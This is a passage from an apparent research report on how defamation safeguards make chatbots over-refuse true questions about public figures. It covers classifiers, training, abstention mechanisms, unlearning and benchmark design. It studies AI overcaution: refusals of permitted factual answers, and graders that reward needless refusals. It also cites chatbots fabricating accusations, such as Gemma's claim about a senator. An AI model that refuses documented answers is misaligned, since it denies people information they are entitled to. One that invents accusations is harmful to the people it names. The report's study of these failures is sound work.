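Even a fairly good classifier could block more true replies than false ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot writes 1,000 replies saying that a politician was convicted of a crime, and 950 of them are true. A classifier that catches 80 percent of the false replies and wrongly flags 10 percent of the true ones will block 40 false replies and 95 true ones, so about 70 percent of what it blocks will be true. This will tend to happen whenever true replies greatly outnumber false ones.

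### Error rates

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) compares Meta's largest Llama 3 model with and without the Llama Guard 3 classifier on English prompts.

| What the classifier checked | Defamation violations | False refusals, all categories together |
|---|---|---|
| The user's prompt | −86% | +95% |
| The model's reply | −100% | +25% |
| Both | −100% | +102% |

Checking replies worked better than checking prompts and caused a much smaller rise in false refusals. One likely reason is that a question such as "Has the mayor taken bribes?" is neither true nor false, so a classifier that sees only the question has to predict the answer. These are relative changes, and doubling a low rate of false refusals may still leave it low. The paper reports false refusals only for all categories together, so we can't tell from it how many of the extra refusals came from the defamation category. A developer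 worried about those refusals can turn that category off and keep the others.

According to Meta's documentation, the classifier wrongly flags 4 percent of harmless replies in ordinary English. In a test of conversations that used a search tool, it wrongly flagged about 17 percent of harmless material. Both rates combine all the categories, and the tests used different material, so the rates are only loosely comparable. The higher rate is still worrying for questions about public figures, because looking up the record is the best way for a chatbot to answer them accurately.

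*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) counted refusals that chatbots wrote themselves and sorted the prompts into Llama Guard's categories. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 17 percent of prompts about defamation, its lowest rate in any category, and 92 percent of those about violent crimes. The study excluded blocks by the provider's service, so it can't show how often a filter or classifier blocks a true statement.

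A German test shows more clearly how hard it is to recognise unlawful statements from their wording. Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, asked models to find tweets that broke Germany's criminal laws on insult and defamation. The label designers had run into the same problem as Meta. Under their scheme, the assessment of a disparaging tweet stops if it states a fact rather than an opinion, because a court would need evidence from outside the tweet.

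Even when prompted with the legal test and some examples, the best of four open models missed 26 percent of the tweets labelled criminal. It wrongly flagged about five tweets for every four it flagged correctly. A small model with extra training on the task raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than half of the criminal tweets. The researchers concluded that such models could help human reviewers sort posts but should not moderate them alone. Tweets are often ruder than chatbot replies, so the exact rates may not apply to chatbots.

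### Written rules in place of fixed categories

Some newer classifiers use a policy written by the developer instead of fixed categories. A developer could in principle forbid unsupported accusations but explicitly allow accurate reports of court rulings. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models apply such policies, using 1,000 conversations between users and a chatbot built from 300 borderline scenarios, 30 of them about defamation. In one scenario, a user wants to edit a wiki biography's paragraph about a scientist's alleged data fabrication. In another, a user is rewriting a police-blotter post that names uncharged suspects. A third involves an obituary sidebar that accuses a dead mayor of taking bribes, which would fall outside Llama Guard's definition of defamation because that definition covers only the living.

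Each model had to list every rule the chatbot broke. At the easiest level, each rule stood alone. The middle level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest rewrote the policies in invented terms. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, got the complete list right in 54 percent of cases at the easiest level, 35 percent at the middle level and 13 percent at the hardest. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, a model built to apply custom policies, scored 39, 2 and 0.2 percent. These scores cover all ten subjects in the benchmark, and newer models may do better.

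The middle level is the most relevant to defamation because much there depends on exceptions such as the fair report privilege. A policy's carefully worded exception for court records will not help much if the classifier often misapplies exceptions.

Zhang and colleagues also found that in 54 percent of the GPT-5.5 failures they sampled on basic rules, the model had matched words in the conversation without checking what the chatbot meant. In one case, the rule barred the chatbot from suggesting that AI could qualify as a co-author of a paper. GPT-5.5 flagged the chatbot for saying that "some might argue" AI deserved credit, even though the chatbot added that most academic guidelines ruled out co-authorship. A classifier that makes this mistake might also flag a reply saying that prosecutors accused the mayor of bribery but a court acquitted the mayor.

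All the people in SafePyramid are fictional, so there is no public record to check the accusations against. The benchmark tests whether a model can follow rules about accusations, not whether it can recognise a true one.

### Google's withdrawal of Gemma

In autumn 2025 Google responded to a complaint by withdrawing a whole model, Gemma, from AI Studio, its website for testing models. Google also lets developers download the Gemma models. According to BusinessGhana's *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio*, someone asked Gemma whether Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had been accused of rape. Gemma replied that a state trooper had alleged non-consensual acts during her 1987 campaign for the state senate. Blackburn answered that none of it was true, that her campaign was in 1998, and that Gemma's links led to error pages and unrelated articles.

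Blackburn published a letter to Google's chief executive on Friday, October 31. Hours later, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio. The company was vague about its reasons, but the timing strongly suggests that the letter prompted the removal (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*). According to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025), Google said Gemma was not meant for consumers' factual questions, and developers could still access it through the API.

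The withdrawal was much broader than a name filter. An answer about one senator led to people losing access to Gemma in AI Studio even for writing code or summarising documents. But the loss of true answers about public figures was probably small, since Gemma was a poor source for them and Google offered its main chatbot, Gemini, elsewhere.

Removing the model from AI Studio also failed to settle the complaint. On November 21 Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google again, and her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025) accused the company of failing to respond meaningfully. If nobody has ever made the accusation the model described, as Blackburn maintains, the best reply to the original question would have been that there is no record of one. The removal stopped the false answer in AI Studio but did not give users this correction.

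## How training can make a model reluctant to discuss people

A chatbot with no name filter and no safety classifier may still refuse to say whether a mayor faced bribery charges, because the model itself can learn to refuse. Developers train models to decline requests that could hurt someone and to abstain when they lack reliable information. Either kind of training can also make a model refuse questions it could have answered truthfully. No published study appears to measure how much of this over-refusal comes from efforts to avoid defamation, but several studies explain parts of the process.

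### "I should not say" and "I do not know"

A language model gets most of its factual knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue a text but has not yet learned to act as an assistant. It learns most of its refusals afterwards, in post-training. Developers first give it example conversations to imitate, then reward it for replies rated highly by human graders or by models that stand in for them.

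*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) sorts 8,650 refusals from public post-training data into two broad groups. In a "should not" refusal, the model declines because of a law, a privacy concern or some other rule. In a "cannot" refusal, which includes abstention, the model lacks something the task requires, such as the ability to draw or the necessary information.

For the invented mayor from the earlier example, "I can't discuss allegations about real people" is a "should not" refusal, while "I don't have reliable information about this mayor" is a "cannot" refusal. Giving the model the ethics board's ruling should remove the reason for the "cannot" refusal, but it would not remove a rule against discussing allegations.

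The public data does not show how many refusals concern accusations against people, because the 16 categories do not include defamation. A refusal to repeat an accusation would presumably count as legal compliance or privacy. The privacy category also covers some lawful requests, such as searches of public records. Of the 100 harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct, a test set that von Recum and colleagues review, ten ask for defamation and ten for false accusations. Refusing to write a smear is reasonable, but a model also has to learn to distinguish such requests from questions about court records.

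Training examples often make it hard for a model to learn whether a refusal is due to harm or ignorance. When four people independently labelled 501 of the refusals, all four agreed on a single category in only 27 percent of cases. In about 10 percent, they chose four or more categories between them. The researchers had deliberately picked unusual examples, so typical refusals are probably easier to classify. But many refusals in the data gave no reason, and a model that learns to imitate "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" may not learn which reason applied.

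### How a rule against harm can reach true statements

Developers keep most of their post-training data private, so outsiders can't trace a chatbot's refusal to the examples that caused it. This section combines public evidence with some inference.

Suppose a developer writes a training example in which a user asks for a post falsely accusing a councillor of fraud, and the assistant correctly declines. Training on this example makes the model more likely to refuse that request, but also other requests it treats as similar. If the developer includes few examples of accurate answers about real fraud cases, the model has little from which to learn when it should answer.

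Grading can make a model more reluctant to discuss people when the developer sets rewards that favour refusing over risking a lawsuit. If a grader gives 1 point for an accurate answer, 0 for a refusal and −4 for a false accusation, a model that answers accurately three times out of four and makes a false accusation the fourth time averages −0.25 points per answer, so training pushes it towards refusal.

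A grader's mistakes can also teach a model to refuse questions that it answers perfectly. If a model is always right about politicians' criminal records, but the grader cannot look those records up and mistakes one true answer in four for a false accusation, the average score for answering is again −0.25. These scores are invented, and there seems to be no public evidence that real graders penalize false accusations about people more than needless refusals.

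There is evidence that the tests for graders sometimes reward needless refusals. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, checked seven benchmarks, four of which test how well a grader picks the better of several replies. They ran 114 models on the benchmarks' 20,986 questions and looked for labels that the more capable models tended to reject. For each question, they compared two statistical models, one in which the strongest systems always match the label and one in which they never do, and suspected an error if the second fitted better. About 95 percent of the 200 most suspicious labels were wrong, judging by reference labels from GPT-5.4.

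Some of the wrong labels marked a refusal of a harmless request as the better reply. In RewardBench, one of the benchmarks, a user wants help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence. One reply provides a template and explains that it isn't legal advice, but the label marks a refusal as better. In RewardBench 2, the label marks a refusal on copyright grounds as better than a short piece of *Game of Thrones* fan fiction.

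In another item, closer to a question about someone's record, the user asks where to find the tax records of Princess Mononoke, the heroine of a Japanese animated film. Both replies refuse on privacy grounds and neither mentions that she is fictional, so a grader has no sensible answer to reward.

These examples show that a refusal can win when it shouldn't, but they don't show that this is common. Land and Bikel found only eight of the 583 items in RewardBench's safety section suspicious enough to review by hand. RM-Bench, another of the benchmarks, was designed to penalise over-refusal by marking the helpful reply as preferred when a harmless request sounds alarming. The examples also concern fences, fan fiction and a cartoon character, whereas a false statement about a real politician could do much more damage.

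Developers use benchmarks to choose graders, so errors in a benchmark can affect that choice. One grader, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched 78 percent of the suspicious labels, compared with 38 percent for similar graders. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it to score well on them. Most of the suspicious labels did not involve refusals, but a grader that learns errors favoring needless refusals could pass that preference on to a chatbot.

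### Words that trigger a refusal

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers an explanation for how a justified refusal spreads to harmless questions. The researchers took harmful requests from training data, removed only the words that made the intent harmful, and called what remained "refusal triggers". The harmless questions that a model refused were closer to these triggers in its internal representation than the ones it answered.

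In the councillor's case, the harmful request might be "Write a post falsely accusing Councillor Lee of fraud." Without the words "falsely accusing", this is a request for a post about a named politician and fraud. A question about the councillor's actual fraud conviction also contains the name and the word "fraud", so it could trigger the same refusal. This example is hypothetical, and the study's evidence is about harmful requests in general rather than questions about people.

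*Blind Refusal* (2026) describes the same general problem, in which safety training makes models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It cites an earlier comparison of 32 leading systems, where those scoring higher on safety also tended to refuse more harmless requests. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This suggests that developers often make models safer in ways that also increase over-refusal, though a correlation across companies' products cannot show which part of their training is responsible.

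The effect may also be weaker for defamation than for other harms. As noted earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined prompts about defamation less often than prompts in any other category. If a name near the word "fraud" reliably triggered refusals, we might expect it to decline them more often.

### How models learn to abstain

Abstention training addresses a different problem, which is that a base model asked about an obscure person will usually produce plausible text, whether or not it is true. Developers therefore add examples in which the assistant's response is "I don't know." Google reported that such examples improved the factual accuracy of its Gemma 2 models, and Meta documented similar training for Llama 3.1.

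One common method is to ask the model many questions before this training, keep its correct answers as examples, and replace the wrong ones with "I don't know". *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) traces the resulting over-refusal to two conflicts in the data. In a "static" conflict, similar questions get opposite treatment. For example, the model may have been right about one small-town mayor's ethics fine and wrong about another's. It then has to learn to answer one question and decline the other, and because they are so similar, it can end up declining both.

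A "dynamic" conflict arises because the model changes during training. It may become able to answer a question that it got wrong at the start, but the target response in the training example is still "I don't know", so the model learns to refuse a question it can now answer. Neither conflict depends on concern about defamation, so over-refusals about people could arise without it.

### Known and unknown names

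In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the signals inside a model that lead it to answer or abstain. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then compared the two groups using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler components.

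One component was active almost exclusively for known names, such as LeBron James, and another for unknown ones, such as the invented player Wilson Brown. A single extra letter could change which one was active, as "Michael Jordan" activated the "known" component and "Michael Joordan" the "unknown" one.

To test whether these components affected refusals, the researchers changed the model's internal state from *x* to *x* + *αd*, where *d* is the direction of a component and *α* sets the strength of the change. Strengthening the "unknown" component made the smallest Gemma 2 model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown things, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" component made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

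The researchers found these components in the base model, before it had learned to abstain. Post-training therefore seems to have linked an existing familiarity signal to the new behaviour of abstaining. The "unknown" component also interfered with the parts of the model that retrieve facts about a name. The refusal and the failure to retrieve a fact may therefore have the same cause, so a model that refuses may not have retrieved an answer at all.

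Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a group of internal features, like those in Gemma, pushes Claude to reply that it lacks enough information. When the question is about someone familiar, such as Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress that default and Claude answers. For "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name, the default remains and Claude declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, Claude claimed that Batkin played chess.

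The "known entity" features may also suppress a refusal without any intervention when a name is familiar but the relevant facts are not, and Claude then makes something up. For example, it credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous image recognition paper he did not write. When the researchers suppressed the "known" features strongly enough, Claude refused instead.

Some false accusations could begin the same way. Brian Hood's name may have been familiar enough to switch off the refusal and leave the model to guess his role in the scandal, though nobody has shown this.

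The opposite misfire would cause an over-refusal. A model may have learned about a small-town mayor's ethics fine from a few articles, but if the mayor's name doesn't activate the "known" features, the model will still respond that it has no information. Training that strengthens the default refusal would prevent some fabrications but cause more of these over-refusals. Minor public figures would be affected most because their names are less familiar, though their records may still matter a great deal to local voters.

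It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary use. To cause it, Ferrando and colleagues had to make a change about twice as large as the model's normal internal activity. In Claude, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to produce a refusal about Michael Jordan. The experiments tested facts such as which sport someone plays, so they don't show whether a criminal record would make either model more reluctant.

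### Training a model to refuse questions about chosen people

A developer could also train a model to refuse all questions about a particular person. *Learning to Refuse* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this as a way to honour deletion requests under European privacy law. Unlike ChatGPT's name filter, this refusal would be part of the model, so it would also affect products that other companies build on the model.

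The researchers selected 2,492 people from Wikipedia and had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each. They then kept the 466 people about whom Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered at least 80 percent of the questions correctly. Their goal was to train the model to refuse questions about a tenth of these people and keep answering questions about the rest.

Their method has three parts:

1. Replace each answer about a chosen person with a refusal that includes the name, such as "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about" followed by the name.
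2. Create more examples by swapping names. "What is Robert Burns's nationality?" becomes a question about the comedian Darrell Hammond, and if Hammond is one of the chosen people, the model learns to refuse it.
3. Train on ordinary answers about other people at the same time, so that the model learns whom the refusal does not cover.

The last part was essential. The table compares the method with a simpler one that teaches the model to reply "I don't know" without mentioning the name. All figures are relative to the original model's correct answers, on questions the researchers kept out of training.

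| Training | Correct answers removed about chosen people | Correct answers kept about other people |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals with the name, nothing about others | 100% | 0.06% |
| "I don't know", nothing about others | 96% | 3% |
| Refusals with the name, plus answers about others | 81% | 76% |
| "I don't know", plus answers about others | 90% | 61% |

Without training examples about other people, the model stopped correctly answering questions about almost everyone. It kept most of its other abilities, and its average accuracy on five unrelated language tests fell only from 62 to 55 percent. The refusal had apparently spread from the chosen people to people in general.

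Even at the best balance in the table, the model lost about a quarter of its correct answers about other people. An alternative, which penalised the model for drifting from its original answers about other people, removed 94 percent of the correct answers about the chosen people but kept only 68 percent of those about others. The scores count only correct answers, so they don't show how many of the lost answers became refusals and how many became mistakes. However, Liu and colleagues observed that "I don't know" training made the model refuse questions it should have answered. They suggest that a reply without a name doesn't teach the model whom the refusal is about.

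Choosing fewer people made the damage worse. When the chosen people made up 1 percent of the group, or about five people, the drift-penalty version kept 28 percent of the correct answers about everyone else. When they made up 20 percent, it kept 71 percent. This happened because the researchers used only as many examples about other people as about the chosen ones, so with a short list the model had very few ordinary answers to train on. A developer that trained a model to refuse questions about a handful of complainants would need to include many more examples about other people.

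The study used one fairly small model from 2024, and its purpose was to protect privacy. The training removed everything about a person, including their nationality. If it had been applied to Hood, it would have blocked true answers along with the false one, as the name filter did, and it might also have kept users from getting true answers about other politicians.

### Newer research on spillover

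More recent research on this kind of damage mostly concerns unlearning, which tries to remove information from a model rather than teach it to refuse. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) uses the term "collateral forgetting" for harm to predictions that the model would have kept if developers had retrained it without the unwanted data. The paper analyzes two simplified systems mathematically to explain why the harm is concentrated near the removed examples.

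Experiments on language models fit this prediction. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that unlearning hurt performance most on the retained examples closest to the forgotten ones in the model's internal representation. In *PreUnlearn* (2026), the damage decreased with distance from the forgotten information for every combination of model and unlearning method. It also depended on what the model had to forget, varying by a factor of 2.15 across 100 sets of removed information with one method on Llama 3.1 8B.

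*PrivUn* (2026) studied the removal of personal data from models and found that the effects spread through shared internal representations rather than explicit relationships such as social networks. Removing one mayor's bribery charge might therefore damage facts about an unrelated mayor with similar press coverage more than facts about the first mayor's family. If learned refusals spread in the same way, a model would be most likely to withhold true answers about people whose records resemble the complainant's. That is a reasonable guess, but a refusal can leave the underlying knowledge intact, so refusals may spread differently from the effects of removing data.

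### An experiment that would show the cause

Researchers could test whether training a model to avoid defamation causes over-refusal by comparing two copies of the same base model. Both would get the same post-training, but one would also get examples and rewards meant to prevent defamation, while the other would get the same amount of extra training on an unrelated subject. The researchers would then ask both copies about documented matters, such as convictions and ethics rulings. If the copy with the defamation training consistently declined more of these questions over several training runs, that training would be the cause.

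They should also ask look-alike questions, for which no such record exists, to see whether the training reduced false accusations. Harmless questions about the same people would help to separate a rule about harm from abstention. If each behaviour spread in the way described above, the model should respond roughly like this:

| Question | If a rule about harm has spread | If abstention has spread |
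|---|---|---|
| Where was a famous senator born? | Answers | Answers |
| Was the senator convicted of fraud? | Refuses | Answers |
| Where was a small-town mayor born? | Answers | Refuses |
| Did an ethics board fine the mayor? | Refuses | Refuses |

Voters are most likely to need an answer to the question about the mayor's fine, but that question alone can't distinguish the two causes.

No published experiment appears to compare models trained with and without defamation-avoidance data. The closest is *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), which trained models to abstain and to refuse harmful requests, and varied the order. When safety training came first, the models refused harmful requests reliably but became much worse at answering factual questions. When abstention training came first, they learned both kinds of refusal and kept most of their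 knowledge. The order of training can therefore change how many true answers a model loses, even when the aims stay the same. But the paper tested safety training as a whole, so its results can't isolate the effect of defamation examples.

A small version of the missing experiment should be practical. Each of Liu and colleagues' training runs took only one to two hours on two graphics processors, and anyone can download a base model such as Llama. The result might not hold for the largest commercial chatbots, whose developers combine many kinds of training. Those developers could run the test on their own models by leaving out the relevant examples, if they can identify them.

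## How to measure the answers lost

A test of over-refusal has to start from questions with documented answers, because a refusal loses a true answer only if one exists. It also has to include questions about baseless accusations. Otherwise, a model that readily invents crimes could look more helpful than a careful one. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* described in 2023 how ChatGPT, when asked about a person's crimes, might report a real accusation, truthfully say that it knew of none, or make one up.

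### Building the test

Researchers could build such a test in six steps:

1. Choose public figures of varying fame, from presidents to small-town mayors.
2. Collect documented facts about them, such as convictions, acquittals and ethics fines, with a source and a date for each.
3. Write a question about each fact, and a look-alike question with nearly the same wording for which no such record exists.
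4. Add neutral questions about the same people, such as where they were born.
5. Put every question to the model several times, in separate conversations and slightly different words.
6. Have people who can see the sources grade the replies, or at least check a large sample of an automated grader's work.

The fame of the people in a test matters because models are much less accurate about obscure people. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) had ChatGPT write short biographies and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The share of supported claims fell from 80 percent for the best-known people to 16 percent for the most obscure. A test that covered only famous people would miss most of the cases in which a model has good reason to hesitate.

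Each fact needs a date because records change. If an appeal court overturns a conviction after a model's training ends, calling the person "convicted" may now be defamatory, even though it was true during training.

The look-alike questions need the most care. Suppose an ethics board fined one mayor for hiding a gift. The documented question is whether a board ever fined that mayor, and the look-alike is the same question about a mayor of similar fame whom no board has fined. If the look-alikes were mostly about obscure people, a model could avoid false accusations just by refusing to discuss anyone obscure. Nobody can prove that no record exists, so the researchers should note which archives they searched and when. They may also want to keep these questions private, since a published list that pairs real names with crimes could start rumours.

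Neutral questions help to show whether a model refuses because it knows nothing about the person or because it follows a rule against discussing accusations, as in the training experiment described earlier. But a model that knows where the mayor was born may still know nothing about the fine, so a stricter check is to paste the ethics ruling into the conversation and ask about the fine again.

### Four rates

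The replies yield four rates:

- The unwarranted refusal rate is the number of documented questions that the model declines, divided by all documented questions.
- The false accusation rate is the number of look-alike questions to which the model replies with an invented damaging claim, divided by all look-alike questions.
- Accuracy on attempted answers is the number of correct answers to documented questions, divided by the correct and wrong answers together.
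- The omission rate is the number of attempted answers that leave out an important, well-documented fact, divided by all attempted answers.

The first rate includes refusals by a model that didn't know the answer, which is why the neutral questions matter. The last rate depends on what a full answer must contain, which the researchers have to decide in advance. For the invented mayor, a full answer would include the 2019 fine, the 2021 charge and the 2022 acquittal.

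Wrong answers to documented questions also need to be checked for false accusations, because the second rate counts only look-alike questions and so misses them. If the mayor was fined, "the mayor went to prison" is a false accusation, while "No, the mayor was never fined" is false but flattering.

A single score combining the four rates would be convenient but hard to interpret, as similar scores have been. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined how 81 models did on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests whose results developers often report as one number. Treating refusal as three separate abilities, for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, predicted whether a model would pass a given item better than treating it as a single tendency. If refusals of harmful requests don't form one trait, a score that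 adds refusals to accuracy would be even harder to interpret.

### An example with three models

Suppose researchers put 100 documented and 100 look-alike questions to three models. All the figures here are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented: correct | 90 | 45 | 88 |
| Documented: refused | 6 | 54 | 10 |
| Documented: wrong | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Look-alike: false accusations | 12 | 2 | 2 |
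| Unwarranted refusal rate | 6% | 54% | 10% |
| Accuracy on attempted answers | 95.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| False accusation rate | 12% | 2% | 2% |

Model B makes 10 fewer false accusations than Model A but refuses 48 more documented questions, almost five for each accusation it avoids. Model C makes as few false accusations as B but refuses only four more documented questions than A, so B's reduction in false accusations was possible with 44 fewer refusals. A developer who compared only A and B might wrongly conclude that all 48 were necessary.

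That doesn't tell the developer how to fix B. If C does better because it can search court records, then B probably needs the same access, and training it to refuse less might only make it guess.

B and C both score 97.8 percent for accuracy on attempted answers, although C gives nearly twice as many correct answers. This measure is the most likely to make a model that refuses too much look better than it is, because it excludes every question the model declines.

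The trade-off between A and B also depends on what people ask. The test has equal numbers of documented and look-alike questions, but users may ask about real scandals far more often than imaginary ones. If they asked ten documented questions for every look-alike, B would refuse 480 more questions than A to avoid the same 10 accusations. B would compare better during an election full of false rumours, when more of the questions would be look-alikes.

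Two false accusations in 100 look-alike questions are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6 to 7 percent, so B and C might differ more than the table shows. The gap between 54 and 10 refusals, however, is much too large to be due to chance. Comparing two careful models on false accusations would take at least several hundred look-alike questions.

The table also doesn't show omissions. If 20 of C's 90 attempted answers mentioned a charge but left out the acquittal, its omission rate would be 22 percent, and C would look much less impressive.

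### What refusal benchmarks capture

Existing tests cover parts of this design. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. Twenty-five of the safe questions ask for details about public figures and institutions that would be private for anyone else. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, refused three of these, including one asking where Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had his office. GPT-4 fully refused two and partly refused one.

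Dates of birth and office addresses rarely damage anyone's reputation, so these results are weak evidence about defamation. One XSTest question is about the criminal history of Harry Potter, a fictional character. GPT-4 was much more reluctant to answer questions about fictional characters than about real public figures, and fully refused 13 of the 25 privacy questions about fictional characters.

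The scoring is a bigger limitation. XSTest counts any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, however inaccurate, so a model that invented a conviction would pass. The unsafe prompts also can't stand in for look-alike questions, because a model should usually refuse an unsafe prompt, while a good answer to a look-alike question is that the model knows of no such record.

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), the source of the correlation between safety and over-refusal described earlier, automated the writing of such questions. One model generated harmful prompts and rewrote them as harmless ones, and three other models voted on whether the results were safe. This produced 80,000 prompts in ten categories, along with 600 harmful ones. The categories include privacy and harassment but not defamation, and the prompts aren't based on documented facts about anyone. For example,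 one is a request for legitimate ways to protect one's assets from being discovered.

Most developers use a smaller "hard" set of about 1,000 prompts, each already refused by at least three large or recent models. Claude 3 Opus refused 91 percent of them. Selecting prompts this way makes differences between models easier to see, but it also means that the 91 percent does not show how often an ordinary user would be refused.

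Both benchmarks are now mostly outdated as measures of the best models. By the time OR-Bench came out, Llama 3 70B could already answer nearly all of XSTest's safe questions. A good result on either benchmark also doesn't show whether a model will report that a real person was fined for an ethics violation.

### Checking biographies claim by claim

FActScore measures accuracy, which the refusal benchmarks don't. Min and colleagues asked models for biographies of 183 people, had annotators split each biography into short claims, and compared the claims with Wikipedia. A biography with *n* claims, of which Wikipedia supports *s*, scores *s*/*n*. A model's FActScore is its average score across the biographies it wrote, excluding refusals.

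ChatGPT scored 58 percent. It declined to write about 14 percent of the people, and those refusals didn't lower its score. A model could therefore raise its score by declining to write about anyone who was difficult to write about, much as Model B does in the example.

A biography can also score well while leaving out something essential. Min and colleagues cite a short biography of Mary I of England that explains how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. Similarly, a biography of the invented mayor could get full marks if it included the bribery charge but not the acquittal. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of claims alongside the score. These figures would reveal frequent refusals and very short biographies, but not a long biography that omits the acquittal.

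The score also weights every claim equally. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 claims, so a biography with 34 true claims and one invented bribery conviction would score 97 percent.

Later versions of the method help with some of this. *It's All Training* (2026) separates claims that Wikipedia contradicts from those it neither supports nor contradicts, which matters for a minor official whose fine was reported only in a local paper. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) groups claims by the person they seem to describe before checking them, so it might catch the kind of mix-up that attributed a terrorist's conviction to Jeffery Battle. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, still doesn't measure missing facts automatically.

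To measure omissions, researchers would have to reverse the procedure, starting with the list of documented facts and checking which of them appear in the reply.

### Tests that a refusal always passes

Some safety tests count a refusal as a success, which can be reasonable for the question being tested. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team behind Apertus 1.5, a pair of open Swiss models, tested them for defamation before release. Testers asked about private people in five languages. They tried to get the models to accept a made-up lawsuit as real and to write biographies that mixed fact and error.

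The models almost always rejected the invented lawsuit, except in Serbian, the one language in the test with relatively little training data. They usually refused to write the biographies, and when they did write one, they added disclaimers or kept it too vague to identify anyone. The team counted these refusals as good results. That makes sense for private people, since most have little public record and a wrong biography can do real harm. But the test had no matching questions about public figures and real lawsuits, so a model that denied every lawsuit and refused every biography would have passed.

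That counterpart matters because a model that refuses many prompts may be declining biographies for reasons that have little to do with the people in them. The smaller of these models refused 3.6 percent of OR-Bench's hard prompts after the first stage of post-training and 81.5 percent by the end. The larger model's rate rose from 2.9 to 67.6 percent. Xu and colleagues treat only the trend as meaningful, because a model may properly refuse some of these prompts.

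The team also ran HalluLens, a set of hallucination tests that includes questions about both invented and real things. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model declined 87 percent of the questions about invented things, up from 27 percent for its predecessor. On short factual questions about real things, it was wrong 71.5 percent of the time, against 71.9 percent before, and its correct answers fell from 18.8 to 15.2 percent. The first result alone would make the model seem much more reliable than its predecessor. These questions weren't about accusations, but they show how differently a model can behave when asked about invented things and real ones.

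A benchmark with no harmless questions cannot measure over-refusal. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, collected replies to 9,415 risky Chinese prompts and counted every clean refusal as safe. That suits their purpose of finding unsafe replies, but a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, suggest subtracting the refusal rate on harmless requests from the rate on harmful ones. In one of their tests, a model refused 99 percent of both, which gives a difference of zero.

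A similar comparison works for questions about people. If Model B also refused 54 percent of the look-alike questions, its refusals would seem to depend on the wording or subject rather than on whether a record exists.

### Errors in grading

The simplest way to count refusals is to search replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". When Röttger and colleagues tried this, it miscounted a GPT-4 reply about disposing of a dead pet as a refusal because the reply began, "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". Phrase matching gave GPT-4 a refusal rate of 13.2 percent on safe questions, while classifying the replies by hand gave 8.4 percent, including partial refusals.

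Questions about accusations make the problem worse. The phrase list in *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) counts any reply that opens with "no," as a refusal, including "No, I know of no such conviction", which might be the best possible answer to a look-alike question.

Phrase matching does better on some material. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a hand check in which 63 of 67 flagged replies were real refusals. In the other four, the phrase appeared in the middle of a substantive answer. Checking flagged replies can't reveal refusals that use none of the listed phrases, which may be common when the subject is a politician. For example, "The mayor has served the town for many years, and official sources can tell you more" avoids the question without apologizing.

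Graders need a rule for replies like this, and published rules conflict. *Refusal Steering* (2025) counts a reply as a refusal if it offers praise or points to official channels instead of answering, but not if it gives substantial information with a disclaimer. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) requires an explicit statement that the model won't or can't answer, so the reply about the mayor's years of service would not count. The first rule is better for questions whose answers are documented. It also treats denials of well-documented events as refusals, so a grader needs to check the record to know whether "that never happened" is an evasion or the right answer.

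A third option is to grade how directly each response answers the question. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a scale from 0 for a complete refusal to 100 for a direct answer, with 50 for a partial or heavily hedged one. By design, the scale doesn't measure whether the answer is correct, so a test of accusations would need a separate grade for accuracy.

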